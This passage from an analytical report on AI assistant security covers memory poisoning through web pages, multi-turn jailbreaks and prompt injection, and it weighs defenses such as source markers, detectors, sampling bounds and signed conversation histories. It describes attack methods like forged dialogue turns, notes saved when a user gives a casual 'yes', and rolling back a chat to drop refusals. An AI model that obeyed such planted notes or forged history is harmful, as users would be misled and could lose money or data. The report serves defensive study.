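Researchers have also demonstrated these attacks outside the laboratory. Dash and colleagues list three cases: Johann Rehberger's 2025 work on Google's Gemini, a 2025 report by Palo Alto Networks on Amazon Bedrock, and a February 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security team. Microsoft's report, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, covers what the company calls recommendation poisoning, the commercial version of the kettle note. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests.

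Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks by hand on the ordinary web version of each of three assistants. The false note was saved to memory 24 times on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 times on Kimi K2.6. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in automated tests, so the results show that the method also works on real products, but not how often attacks succeed in general.

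Incident reports soon go out of date, and a vendor that says it "fixed" an attack may have blocked the document that carried it, stopped the assistant from saving claims it reads on web pages, or removed the tool that made the saved note dangerous. Only the second change would have kept the Brand X note out of memory. A buyer should ask which change the vendor made and whether it also deleted notes that assistants had already saved.

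### Keeping false notes out

Asking the user to confirm each new note is an obvious defense, but no published study seems to have measured how many false notes people would reject. One attack that Dash and colleagues tested suggests a weakness. The attacker's text triggers saving the note when the user gives a common affirmative reply, such as agreeing to continue. This was the most successful way of writing to OpenClaw's memory, with a 68% success rate.

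A general "yes" in the chat therefore can't count as consent. The application should show the exact note and its source in a prompt outside the conversation, for example "From a web page: you prefer Brand X kettles. Save this?" The customer would probably notice that this note is wrong. She would find it harder to spot a false note about her employer's network policy, and someone who has to approve dozens of notes a day may stop reading them.

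Source labels can work at the moment of reading. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped outside text in markers that identified it as untrusted and told the assistant not to form memories from it. They also tried instructions alone, both a simple version and one that another model had refined over many rounds. Then they let the attacker adapt to each defense. The table gives the share of false preferences and beliefs that still got into memory, with the result against the adapted attack in brackets:

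| Defense | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Simple instruction | 97% (93%) | 95% (90%) | 87% (99%) |
| Refined instruction | 0% (3%) | 1% (15%) | 6% (65%) |
| Source markers | 70% (84%) | 5% (5%) | 5% (3%) |
| Simple instruction and markers | 16% (26%) | 2% (3%) | 3% (3%) |

On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the markers and the refined instruction stopped nearly every attack. A team can't assume that a setting tested on one model will protect another, even within the same family. The two instructions did little harm to useful memory, since every model still saved most notes that users asked for directly. That check doesn't cover useful facts in documents, which the instructions are also meant to keep out.

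Scanning incoming documents helps mainly against attacks that contain visible commands. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection detectors. The best one caught 84% of attacks with visible commands but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Another caught 23% of all attacks and flagged 53% of harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks didn't improve them much.

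Pulipaka and colleagues had better results with a scanner that finds the attack in a document and removes it, but their attack always contained text designed to trigger a write to memory. That probably explains why the two studies got different results. A scanner can't recognize a false sentence about the reader's kettle preferences as an attack unless it flags web pages that describe the reader.

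A system can give each note a trust score based on its content. Sunil and colleagues built one that scored candidate notes from 0 to 1, stored only those with high scores, and treated older notes as less trustworthy. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which kept out poisoned notes but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 notes, 54 of them poisoned. All 82 had the maximum score, so filtering again at retrieval wouldn't have removed any of the poisoned ones.

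Each run used a single configuration and mostly hostile material, so another threshold might do better. But the scores came largely from a model's assessment of the text, and a well-written lie can pass the same model's assessment twice. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking notes against an independent database. The hospital could do this for patient numbers, but a shop would have no independent record of which kettles a customer likes.

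### Limiting what a stored note can do

An application can limit the effect of false notes that get into memory by treating memory as a source of facts and never of instructions. Leong tested a simple version of this, a filter that removed forwarding instructions from recalled notes, along with any email address that the user hadn't mentioned in the current message. On three Qwen models, the share of runs in which the agent sent the document to the attacker fell from 100% to 0%.

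The filter matches patterns, so an attacker could get past it by disguising an address. Leong presents it only as a proof of concept. It also covers only one route of attack. When Leong removed the recall tool, three other models reread the original document and recovered the instruction from it in 33% to 98% of runs. Defenders therefore have to remove a malicious document from the searchable collection at the same time as the note it produced.

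Separating facts from instructions would not stop a planted note such as "the user prefers Brand X kettles", which is phrased as a fact and contains no instruction. It does protect against notes with instructions to move money or send files, which usually do more damage. For recommendations, the assistant can mention the note it is using so the user can easily correct it.

Source labels are useful at this stage too, if the system saves them with the note. Dash and colleagues propose recording where each note came from, so that retrieval can rank notes from web pages lower or hold them back, but they didn't test this. If the assistant had labeled the kettle note "web page", a rule that only the user can state her preferences would have been enough for the assistant to ignore it.

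### A certificate and its assumptions

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) provides a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed, which the other defenses lack. In the first of the system's two parts, a server signs every note it writes with a secret key and ignores any note without a valid signature. In tests on questions about a fictional company's policies, this cut the success rate of attacks that inserted notes directly into the database from 93–100% to zero.

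Signing memories has the same gap as signing summaries. When an assistant reads the kettle page and the assistant itself saves the claim, the server signs that note like any other. All the attacks in this section that come through web pages and documents would pass the signature check.

The second part deals with those notes by sampling. The system retrieves m candidate notes instead of the k it needs, draws k of them at random and answers the question. It repeats this several times with new draws, a judge labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If t of the candidates are false, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

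p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k notes from m. Sharma used 20 candidates, draws of five and five repetitions. With one false note, p = 15/20 = 0.75, so each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The attacker needs at least three bad draws out of five, and the chance of that is

10 · 0.25³ · 0.75² + 5 · 0.25⁴ · 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This is a worst case because it assumes that every draw containing the false note produces a malicious answer. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. Sharma also tested an attacker who only sent messages and let the agent write the false note itself. That attack succeeded in 65.3% of trials without the defense and 5.3% with it.

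The limit rises to 40.2% with two false notes among the candidates and to 68.4% with three. Keeping it near 10% requires about 19 candidates for every false note, so the operator also has to restrict how much each user can write and reject near-duplicates. A small memory has the same problem, as one false note succeeded 37.8% of the time with only 11 candidates.

The calculation also assumes that a malicious answer needs three votes. With three possible labels, five answers could split into two malicious, two correct and one that is neither. The system has to break such a tie against the malicious answer, because the chance of at least two bad draws is 37%.

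Each of Sharma's test questions came with a known correct answer and a known false one. Without a similar list for a company's own policies, a judge may not recognize a plausible false policy as malicious. But a company that had such a list would hardly need the assistant's memory to answer questions about those policies.

### What protection costs useful memory

Sharma's sampling lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%, and each question took ten model calls instead of one. The drop in accuracy could be larger for personal memory, because the sampling treats true and false notes alike. If the customer has mentioned her nut allergy once, that note also has only a 10.4% chance of appearing in three or more of the five draws. The method therefore works better for facts supported by several notes than for details a user gives only once.

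A rival defense, A-MemGuard, compares the model's answer using memory with its answer without memory, and discards the first if they disagree. In Sharma's comparison, attacks succeeded against it 3.8% of the time, about as often as against SMSR's sampling. But it has a similar drawback. A model can't know a company's internal policies or a customer's allergy without memory, so the check would presumably also discard many answers based on true notes.

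Even before anyone adds a defense, the choice of memory system involves a trade-off between accurate recall and resistance to attack. After the 48 harmless conversations, Yang and colleagues asked each system a question about them. A-MEM and Memora gave the most correct answers, 77% and 75%, but their agents also followed the attacker in the highest share of later tasks. Letta resisted the attack completely and answered 65% correctly. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, but Dash and colleagues saw the same pattern in their two agents.

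An application can avoid some of this burden by matching the protection for each note to what the note could affect. A wrong kettle preference is easy to correct, so the assistant can save it with a source label and mention it when it matters. A note that changes where files or payments go should require the user's explicit approval, and the tool that carries out the action should check the note again. The application should also log which notes it loads into each session. If the Brand X note turns out to be false, the operator can then delete it and use the log to find and delete later notes that the assistant based on it.

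## Comparing multi-turn attacks with one-shot attacks

Fabricated history, context flooding, gradual escalation and planted notes all take more work than a single malicious message. It is hard to measure whether they also achieve more, because an attacker gets more chances to succeed in a conversation than in one message.

### What extra tries achieve on their own

If a single message gets a forbidden answer from a model 5% of the time, five independent attempts raise the rate to

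1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

If attacks succeed in 5% of single messages and 25% of five-turn conversations, five separate messages could produce at least one success nearly as often as one conversation does. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that conversation makes the model five times as vulnerable.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, because some requests nearly always work on a given model and others nearly never do. In the extreme case, 5% of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, so five tries succeed no more often than one. Sending the same messages five times therefore gives a success rate between 5% and 22.6%. The 25% rate for conversations could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points better than repetition, and the tester has to run the repetitions to find out.

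*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less often retries succeed than they would if each try were independent. It replayed jailbreak conversations up to ten times each, using a set that human attackers had written in 2024. On GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 40.2% of the conversations succeeded on the first try, 50.0% within five tries and 55.7% within ten. If the tries had been independent, 92% would have succeeded within five. With a different set of conversations and a small DeepSeek model, the success rate rose from 18.5% on the first try to 48.9% within five, much closer to the 64% expected from independent tries, so no single correction would work for both cases.

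Earlier attempts in a conversation also affect later ones, because every reply stays in the transcript. An early refusal may protect the model later, as experiments by He and colleagues suggested, while a partial answer gives the attacker something to build on. An attacker who starts a new conversation for each attempt loses the partial answers but avoids the effect of earlier refusals. Both kinds of attacker can learn from failures and change the wording, so a conversation adds only the transcript's influence on the next reply. A fair comparison has to isolate that influence.

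Few comparisons control for search budget. As *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out, one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger budget. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its automated attack writes a new invented dialogue after each failure, guided by the scores of earlier ones. On gpt-oss-120b, the attack succeeded on 40% of harmful requests within ten attempts and on 90% within a hundred.

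The scoring rule also affects the comparison. A five-turn conversation has five chances to count as a success if a judge checks every reply, but just one if the judge checks only the last.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is a large comparison published in May 2026 by Cisco, which sells security products. It tested 15 closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Each model received 2,006 single messages and about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 in total), in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

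| Model | Single messages | Five independent tries at that rate | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63.2% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 74.6% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99.5% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 99.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 13.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
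| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 87.5% | 7.9% |

The third column isn't Cisco's. It applies the retry formula to the second column, and the choice of five is only an illustration.

Single-message attacks succeeded against the other four Claude models 2–4% of the time, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 13–16% of the time. Multi-turn attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against GPT-5.4 Mini and about 13% against GPT-5.4 Nano, roughly half the rate for the full GPT-5.4.

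Conley and Chang stress that GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, but five independent tries would account for about half of the final rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, the multi-turn rate is within two points of what five independent tries would give. Real retries usually achieve less than independent ones, so conversation may still have raised the rate on these models. But the increase alone isn't enough to establish that, and Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal.

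The oddest result is that all three Amazon models did much worse against single messages than in conversation. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send one message and stop, so a skilled multi-turn attacker should never do worse than a one-shot attacker. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different material. The single messages included tricks such as impersonation and fake system prompts, and the conversations may not have used the versions that work best on the Nova models. A buyer who saw only the multi-turn results would rank Nova 2 Lite as the safest of the 15 models, although a third of the single messages succeeded against it.

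Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* lists the five main multi-turn strategies: role-play, ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, splitting a request into parts, and Crescendo-style escalation. Averaged over all the models, the strategies' success rates were fairly close, from 20% for Crescendo to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Success therefore depended far more on the model and its settings than on the strategy (the two Grok rows show the effect of settings).

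With about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error is roughly 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4 points for GPT-5.4. The ranking of the four Claude models with rates between 11% and 14% could easily be due to chance.

Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. Its researchers also chose many prompts because they were already known to work well, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use. They tested the models without system instructions or content filters. Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it, but the study gives no figure for the reduction. The study covers models as new as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 or anything released after May 2026.

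An earlier Cisco study, from November 2025, tested eight open models. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports multi-turn success rates from 25.9% on Google's model to 92.8% on Mistral's. Cisco described these as two to ten times the single-turn rates. When the single-turn rate is low, five independent attempts make at least one success almost five times as likely. Retries alone could therefore explain a doubling, but probably not a tenfold increase.

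### When people attack instead of programs

The best-known evidence for multi-turn attacks comes from a 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues, which recruited professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. According to the summary in *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the red-teamers succeeded in conversation more than 70% of the time against defenses that had kept automated single-message attacks to single-digit success rates. Against one defense, CYGNET, the red-teamers succeeded 70.4% of the time, while the automated attacks never succeeded.

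This comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns. People can notice why a model refused and invent a way around it, and they might have done nearly as well by rewriting single messages. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed people limited to one message, or programs that could hold a conversation. The defenses and the automated attacks also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the study did show that the automated tests of the time badly underestimated what a determined person could do.

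It also produced a set of 537 successful conversations of between 2 and 34 turns, the same set that Song and colleagues replayed. Ha and colleagues used it to test whether the attacks needed multiple turns. They took only the attacker's messages from each conversation and combined them into one message, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or code. Then they sent the original conversations and the combined messages to four models from 2024 or earlier.

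| Model | Original conversation | Packed into one message, range of three formats | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues' main result is that single messages succeeded more often than the original conversations, by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure counts a single-message attack as successful if any of three formats worked, so it compares three attempts with one.

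Used individually, the formats work about as well as the conversations. In twelve comparisons, covering three formats on four models, the packed message and the conversation each do better in six. The average difference is less than 2 points.

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the packed messages produced fewer replies with the highest possible harm score than the multi-turn attacks did. On GPT-4o-mini, the share of such replies fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%.

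Two features of the experiment also favor the packed messages. Every attack in the collection had already worked in a live conversation, so the packed messages benefited from a search that used many turns. The replayed conversations couldn't be adapted to the new model, although adapting is much of what a human attacker does.

The experiment suggests that an attacker may need a conversation to discover an attack, but often doesn't need one to repeat it. A shop that ends every chat after five turns would slow down someone looking for a new attack, but would do little against people who copy a finished one from a forum.

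### The same content in different formats

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues kept the content the same and changed only its format. Their automated search had produced invented dialogues, each ending in one of 50 harmful requests. They sent each dialogue as a series of turns with user and assistant labels, and as plain text in a single user message. They also sent the final request alone. The judge scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5. The table gives the share of requests that reached at least 4, followed by the share that reached 5.

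| Target model | Final request alone | Dialogue in one message | Dialogue as labeled turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% / 12% | 72% / 38% | 90% / 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20% / 4% | 62% / 20% | 100% / 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44% / 6% | 94% / 22% | 100% / 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% / 14% | 66% / 36% | 100% / 92% |

Adding the dialogue as plain text raised the average success rate at the lower threshold from 37.5% to 73.5%. At the higher threshold, labeling the turns had the larger effect, raising the average from 29% for plain text to 90%.

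Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns. However, the attacker invented both sides of the labeled turns and sent everything in one request, so the experiment tests fabricated history and provides little evidence about what genuine turns add.

The search also favored labeled turns, the winning format. It made as many as 100 attempts per request, all with labeled turns, and built on the dialogues that scored well. The plain-text versions are copies of dialogues developed for labeled turns. A fair test would run a separate search in each format with the same number of attempts, and the gap might then be much smaller.

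In the same study, ordinary harmful requests never reached a score of 4 on gpt-oss-120b, but the final requests from the dialogues did so 48% of the time when sent alone. The search had probably reworded them into requests the model was more likely to answer.

Earlier experiments conflict on how much the labels matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost no effect, while Wei and colleagues found that the labels helped the attacker on three of four models. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) addresses the question more directly because it included genuine turns. It tested an attack that splits a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces. Sending the pieces in genuine turns worked best on almost all models, imitation turns inside one message came next, and a plain single message worked least well. This attack depends on keeping the pieces apart, so it may benefit from turns more than other attacks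 do.

Song and colleagues built MultiBreak, a collection of 10,389 attack conversations of two to six turns, and compared these with single messages that a different attack program wrote for the same harmful goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. For one type of harm, the success rate of six-turn conversations was 44.8 points higher than that of single messages.

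These results are weaker evidence than they appear. One program wrote the conversations and another wrote the single messages, so writing quality could explain the difference. Song and colleagues also kept only conversations that had already worked on a group of test models. The 44.8-point figure comes from the five types of harm where single messages did worst, and a group chosen for its low scores tends to score higher on almost any second test.

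The choice of judge made an even larger difference. On the small DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83.3% of Song and colleagues' attacks as successful and another counted 26.6%.

Much of an attack's effect seems to come from its wording. In one study, plain text without any turns worked far better than the bare request, and in another it worked about as well as the conversation. Real turns probably make some attacks more effective, but none of these studies gives a reliable estimate of how much, because none had the same attacker make the same number of attempts with and without the earlier turns.

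### How prompt injection differs

The author of a one-shot prompt injection isn't the user and usually never sees the model's reply.

| | One-shot jailbreak | Multi-turn jailbreak | One-shot prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to send one message | Permission to send several, or to write the history | A place to put text that the model will read |
| Cost to the attacker | Low once someone has found a working message | More time, or a program that holds the conversation | One document, which can reach many users |
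| What a filter can examine | The whole attack in one message | Only a part of it in each message | The document, while the user's own messages look normal |
| Who is usually harmed | The operator or the public | The operator or the public | The user |

An operator may pay more for a multi-turn attack than the attacker does, because the model processes the earlier conversation again on every turn. The shop's system instructions take 600 tokens, and each turn adds 400, 100 of them the customer's. The model therefore processes 700 input tokens in the first turn, 1,100 in the second and 2,300 in the fifth, for a total of 7,500 over five turns. Five separate one-message chats would use 3,500. In Ha and colleagues' collection, packing a conversation into one message cut the average length from 2,732 tokens to 1,096.

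Extra messages also give the defender more chances to detect an attack. If a filter catches 10% of attack messages and its results are independent, it will flag about 41% of five-message attacks at least once. But if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will also flag about 5% of harmless five-message chats. Assuming independence is no safer here than it was for the attacker, because a filter that misses the first message of a careful attack may well miss the other four.

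Packing a multi-turn attack into one message doesn't necessarily hide it better from a safety filter. When Ha and colleagues tested their attacks on Meta's Llama Guard 3, it passed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the packed messages, depending on the format. They argue that packed messages evade such filters more easily, but that claim again depends on counting the best of the three formats for each attack.

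An injection usually gets only one try per victim, with no feedback, so the attacker can't adapt to a refusal. But the attacker can make up for this by reaching many victims. If an injection on a web page works 1% of the time and 1,000 people's assistants read the page, it will succeed ten times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. A success rate low enough to be reassuring for a jailbreak can therefore be serious for an injection.

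The defender has to examine the text that comes in through tools and the actions the model takes afterward. Filtering the user's messages won't help, because there is nothing wrong with them.

### A single injection that uses genuine history

Some injections also exploit the conversation without changing it. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) studies an attacker who can read a user's conversation with an assistant but can't edit it. The attacker later places one message where the assistant will find it, such as in an email or on a web page. The message cites a true detail from the conversation as a reason to do something the user never authorized.

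For example, a customer asks her personal assistant about a late parcel. The attacker, who has read the chat, sends her an email that mentions the delay and asks her to pay a fake redelivery fee.

The attack needs unusual access. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it through a malicious plugin or a compromised search system. Anyone with that access has already breached the user's privacy.

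Han and colleagues had a model write five-message conversations based on customer-service and booking dialogues, then tested the attack on AI agents using two standard injection benchmarks. Their main comparison used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model.

| Attack | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard injection from the test set | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| ChatInject, which imitates chat templates | 32.3% | 85.8% |
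| ContextLure | 33.8% | 87.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 67.4% for AgentDojo. In the results table, that number is the share of users' own tasks that the agent completed during the attack, and the attack success rate is 33.8%.

ContextLure was only 1.5 points better than ChatInject on both sets, so reading the victim's conversation gained the attacker little over an existing method that doesn't need it. In a separate test, the basic injection succeeded 24.6% of the time. Adding a true detail from the conversation raised this to 29.5%, while rewriting the message to sound urgent or important, without the detail, raised it to 38.0%. Doing both raised it to 44.6%. The true detail added 5 to 7 points, less than half as much as the urgent or important wording. The conversations were short and artificial, and a long real one might give an attacker better material.

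The whole attack sits in one piece of outside text, so a scanner can examine all of it at once. In Han and colleagues' tests, the best detector cut the success rate from 44.6% to 6.2%. Repeating the user's instructions left it at 21.6%, and marking outside text as data left it at 27.6%.

Defenses that check whether the history is genuine would have no effect here, since the attacker hasn't altered anything. Having the assistant check that the parcel really is late wouldn't help either. Han and colleagues recommend that the application check permission separately, just before the agent acts. In the example, the payment software would ask the customer to approve the fee, even if the email describes her parcel accurately.

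## Deciding who holds the history and how much to keep

A permission check before a payment works whether or not the conversation is genuine. An operator can also protect the conversation itself by deciding who stores the earlier turns and how many of them the model receives. Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft found that their Context Compliance Attack worked on nearly every model they tried. To prevent it, they proposed that the provider either keep the history on its own server or leave it with the client and sign it cryptographically so that the server can detect changes.

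The choice comes up at two levels, because the shop is a client of the model provider and each visitor's browser is a client of the shop. Even if the provider's API stores nothing, the shop can keep its chats on its own server. Visitors then can't replace the assistant's turns, though the provider still has to trust the shop.

### Storing the history with the client or on the server

Client-held history gives developers the most freedom. They can add worked examples, correct a message or start a new branch without a special feature from the provider. The provider doesn't need a database of conversations, but every request includes the whole history, so requests can become very large. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record an increase in the maximum request size from 32 to 128 megabytes in October.

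The provider can still keep copies of the conversation for other purposes, so this arrangement may also be less private than it looks. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, unless it expressly authorizes an exception. A conversation can therefore stay on the provider's servers for a month even though the API still relies on the client to resend it.

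When the server holds the history, it gives each conversation an identifier. The client sends the identifier and the new message, and the server adds the earlier turns. The server also has to check that the identifier belongs to the person using it, or one customer could continue another's chat.

Storing text is cheap on a small scale. At roughly four bytes per token, the shop's 7,000-token transcript takes up 28 kilobytes, and 100,000 such transcripts take up 2.8 gigabytes. A provider with 100 million such chats a day would add 2.8 terabytes daily, not counting backups and images. Russinovich and Salem warn that keeping every user's history could be expensive, and they consider signatures more scalable.

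Privacy is probably the larger burden for the shop, which has to secure the stored chats, delete them when customers ask, and decide how long to keep the rest. Developers also lose some freedom, since they can use worked examples and branches only if the server supports them.

Storing the history on a server prevents forged turns only if the server controls who can write the assistant's messages. OpenAI's *Messages* documents a deprecated set of API calls for threads stored on the server. The call that adds a message has a field for the message's role, and a buyer of a service like this should ask whether customers can set that field to "assistant". An intruder who can edit the database can also change stored turns, so an operator may want to sign them too and keep the key somewhere else.

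### How a signature chain works

If the server signs each reply separately, a customer can delete some replies or move them into another conversation, and each signature will still be valid. Chaining the signatures prevents this by making each one depend on everything before it.

When a message arrives or the model writes a reply, the server computes a short code called a tag:

tₙ = F(K, tₙ₋₁, mₙ)

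Here mₙ is the new message, tₙ₋₁ is the previous tag and K is a secret key that never leaves the server. The starting tag, t₀, covers the conversation's identifier, the customer's account and the system instructions. The client stores the messages and tags and sends them back with the next request. The server recomputes the tags and compares them with the ones it received.

In a toy version with small numbers, each message has a number that stands for its text, and the starting tag is 12. To get the next tag, the server adds the message's number to the previous tag, multiplies the sum by a secret number, 7, and keeps the last two digits.

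| Message | Number | Calculation | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks where her order is | 25 | 7 × (12 + 25) = 259 | 59 |
| The assistant says the parcel leaves tomorrow | 40 | 7 × (59 + 40) = 693 | 93 |
| The customer asks about her office address | 18 | 7 × (93 + 18) = 777 | 77 |
| The assistant offers to redirect the parcel | 33 | 7 × (77 + 33) = 770 | 70 |

Suppose the customer replaces the last reply with one that offers a full refund, and the new reply's number is 86. The server computes 7 × (77 + 86) = 1,141, which gives the tag 41. The customer has only the old tag, 70, which doesn't match, so the server detects the edit.

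If she deletes the assistant's first reply, her second question directly follows her first. The server computes 7 × (59 + 18) = 539 and expects a tag of 39, but the question's tag is 77.

She might also have a genuine refund offer from another chat about a lost parcel. If the previous tag in that chat was 50, the server tagged the offer 52, the last two digits of 7 × (50 + 86) = 952. When she copies the offer and its tag into the present chat, the server computes 41 instead, so the tag is rejected.

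The toy formula is too weak for real use because anyone could work out the 7 from a few examples. A real system would use a standard function such as HMAC, whose tags nobody can feasibly forge without the key.

The tags add little storage, but developers have to return the history exactly as they received it. Worked examples fail the check because the server never signed them, and a history that the application has trimmed also fails. The server could accept worked examples in a separate field that labels them as the developer's text. It could also sign a summary and start a new chain from it.

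### What a valid chain can't detect

The chain shows that the messages are the ones the server processed, in the same order, but not whether the assistant should have written its replies. In the shop's five-turn discount conversation, the assistant itself came up with the 30%, so every tag is valid, including the one on the reply that issues the code. A customer's message also gets a valid tag if she pastes an invented dialogue into it, because the server signs whatever she types as user text.

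A customer can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. If she removes the last two messages in the toy example, the remaining history ends with the tag 93, which is still correct. This lets an attacker drop a refusal and try another wording, as in the attack by Novikova and colleagues. Similarly, if the assistant offers a discount and withdraws it two turns later, a customer can cut the conversation just after the offer and accept it.

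To detect this, the server has to store each conversation's latest tag. A 32-byte tag takes nearly 900 times less space than the 28-kilobyte transcript. The server can reject a request that builds on an older tag or record it as a branch.

Rejecting every rollback would cause problems for honest customers. A customer who corrects her order number goes back to an earlier point in the conversation, and so does an app that lost its connection before it received the reply. Nor would it stop an attacker from starting a new conversation and repeating the messages that led up to the refusal, though the model may answer differently this time. It makes more sense for the shop to allow branches, log them and check an offer's current status before honoring it.

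### Models that people run themselves

Both remedies depend on a server that the attacker doesn't control. For openly released models, Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model so that it rejects any history with an invalid signature.

This probably wouldn't stop someone who runs the model on her own computer. Her copy needs the key to sign its replies, and she can use the same key to sign a forgery. If she can't find the key, she may still be able to remove the check or retrain the model to ignore it. Russinovich and Salem don't describe a working version.

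A business that runs an open model on its own servers can use either remedy just as a large provider can, because its customers can't reach the key or the model's files. Only its staff, or an intruder with their access, could bypass the check.

### What Anthropic's check covers

Anthropic has introduced something close to a signature chain, but it protects the model's reasoning directly and the text of the conversation only indirectly. When Claude reasons before replying, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form as a thinking block, which the client sends back in later turns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a signature on each block lets the API verify that Claude produced it.

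Since September 2026, the API has also checked what comes before the block. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, the check covers the system instructions, the set of tools and every message before the block. Each thinking block also records the one before it, so removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones. By default, the API rejects a request that fails the check. A developer can instead have it drop the affected thinking blocks and answer without them.

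Anthropic enforces this check for every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and on Claude Mythos 5.2, a version for verified organizations. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies by default only to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026.

| What the client does before its next request | Result when Anthropic enforces the check |
|---|---|
| Edits an earlier message and keeps the thinking blocks after it | Error, or the API drops those blocks |
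| Changes the system instructions or an existing tool and keeps the thinking blocks | Error, or the API drops those blocks |
| Adds messages at the end | Accepted |
| Replaces the whole history with a summary in a user message | Accepted, as no thinking blocks remain |
| Removes every thinking block and edits the remaining text | The check has no block to test |

The last row leaves a large gap. Outside tool use, Anthropic lets developers omit the thinking from earlier turns. If developers get this error and don't use the setting that drops blocks, Anthropic advises them to remove all the thinking and retry with just the text. Someone who wants to forge an assistant turn can therefore send a text-only history.

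The documented rules also seem to leave a smaller gap. A reply's text comes after its thinking block, so changing the newest reply alters nothing before an existing block. The next thinking block would then be bound to the altered text. A Context Compliance Attack needs only one forged reply, so forging the newest one would be enough.

Anthropic's security reasons for the check don't include preventing forged conversations. The developer guide explains that reasoning produced under one set of instructions shouldn't be replayed under another, possibly hostile, set. Anthropic's customer notice, also titled *Preserved thinking*, gives the main purpose as preventing distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Someone who altered the earlier messages could make the model reveal its encrypted reasoning as readable text. Anthropic adds that distilled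 models can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards.

On several recent models, a thinking block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. This restriction is meant to keep a leaked transcript from exposing private reasoning and to stop distillers from moving their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban. A shop that signs its own chats should likewise include the account in the starting tag, or a visitor could load someone else's valid conversation.

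The check can still help a developer find accidental or unauthorized changes. On older accounts, where Anthropic's API doesn't enforce the check, it can report the blocks that fail. A sudden series of failures after a software update probably means a bug, while a failure in a single customer's session may deserve a closer look.

This creates compatibility work for developers. An application changes text that the check covers if it puts the current time in its system instructions on each request, or if it adds a reminder in one turn and removes it in the next. Anthropic offers system messages that developers can insert partway through a conversation, including a kind that applies for only one turn. An old reminder sent this way stays in the list of messages, but the model no longer receives it.

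Signatures can also fail when nobody has changed anything. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes a January incident in which the API rejected thinking blocks that customers had received on one cloud platform and sent back on another. Anthropic's temporary advice was not to mix platforms. An operator that signs its own history needs a plan for such failures. The shop might offer to start a new chat, but it shouldn't quietly accept a history whose signature fails.

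The newer Claude models' refusal of prefilled replies is separate from this check, and Anthropic applies it whether or not thinking is turned on.

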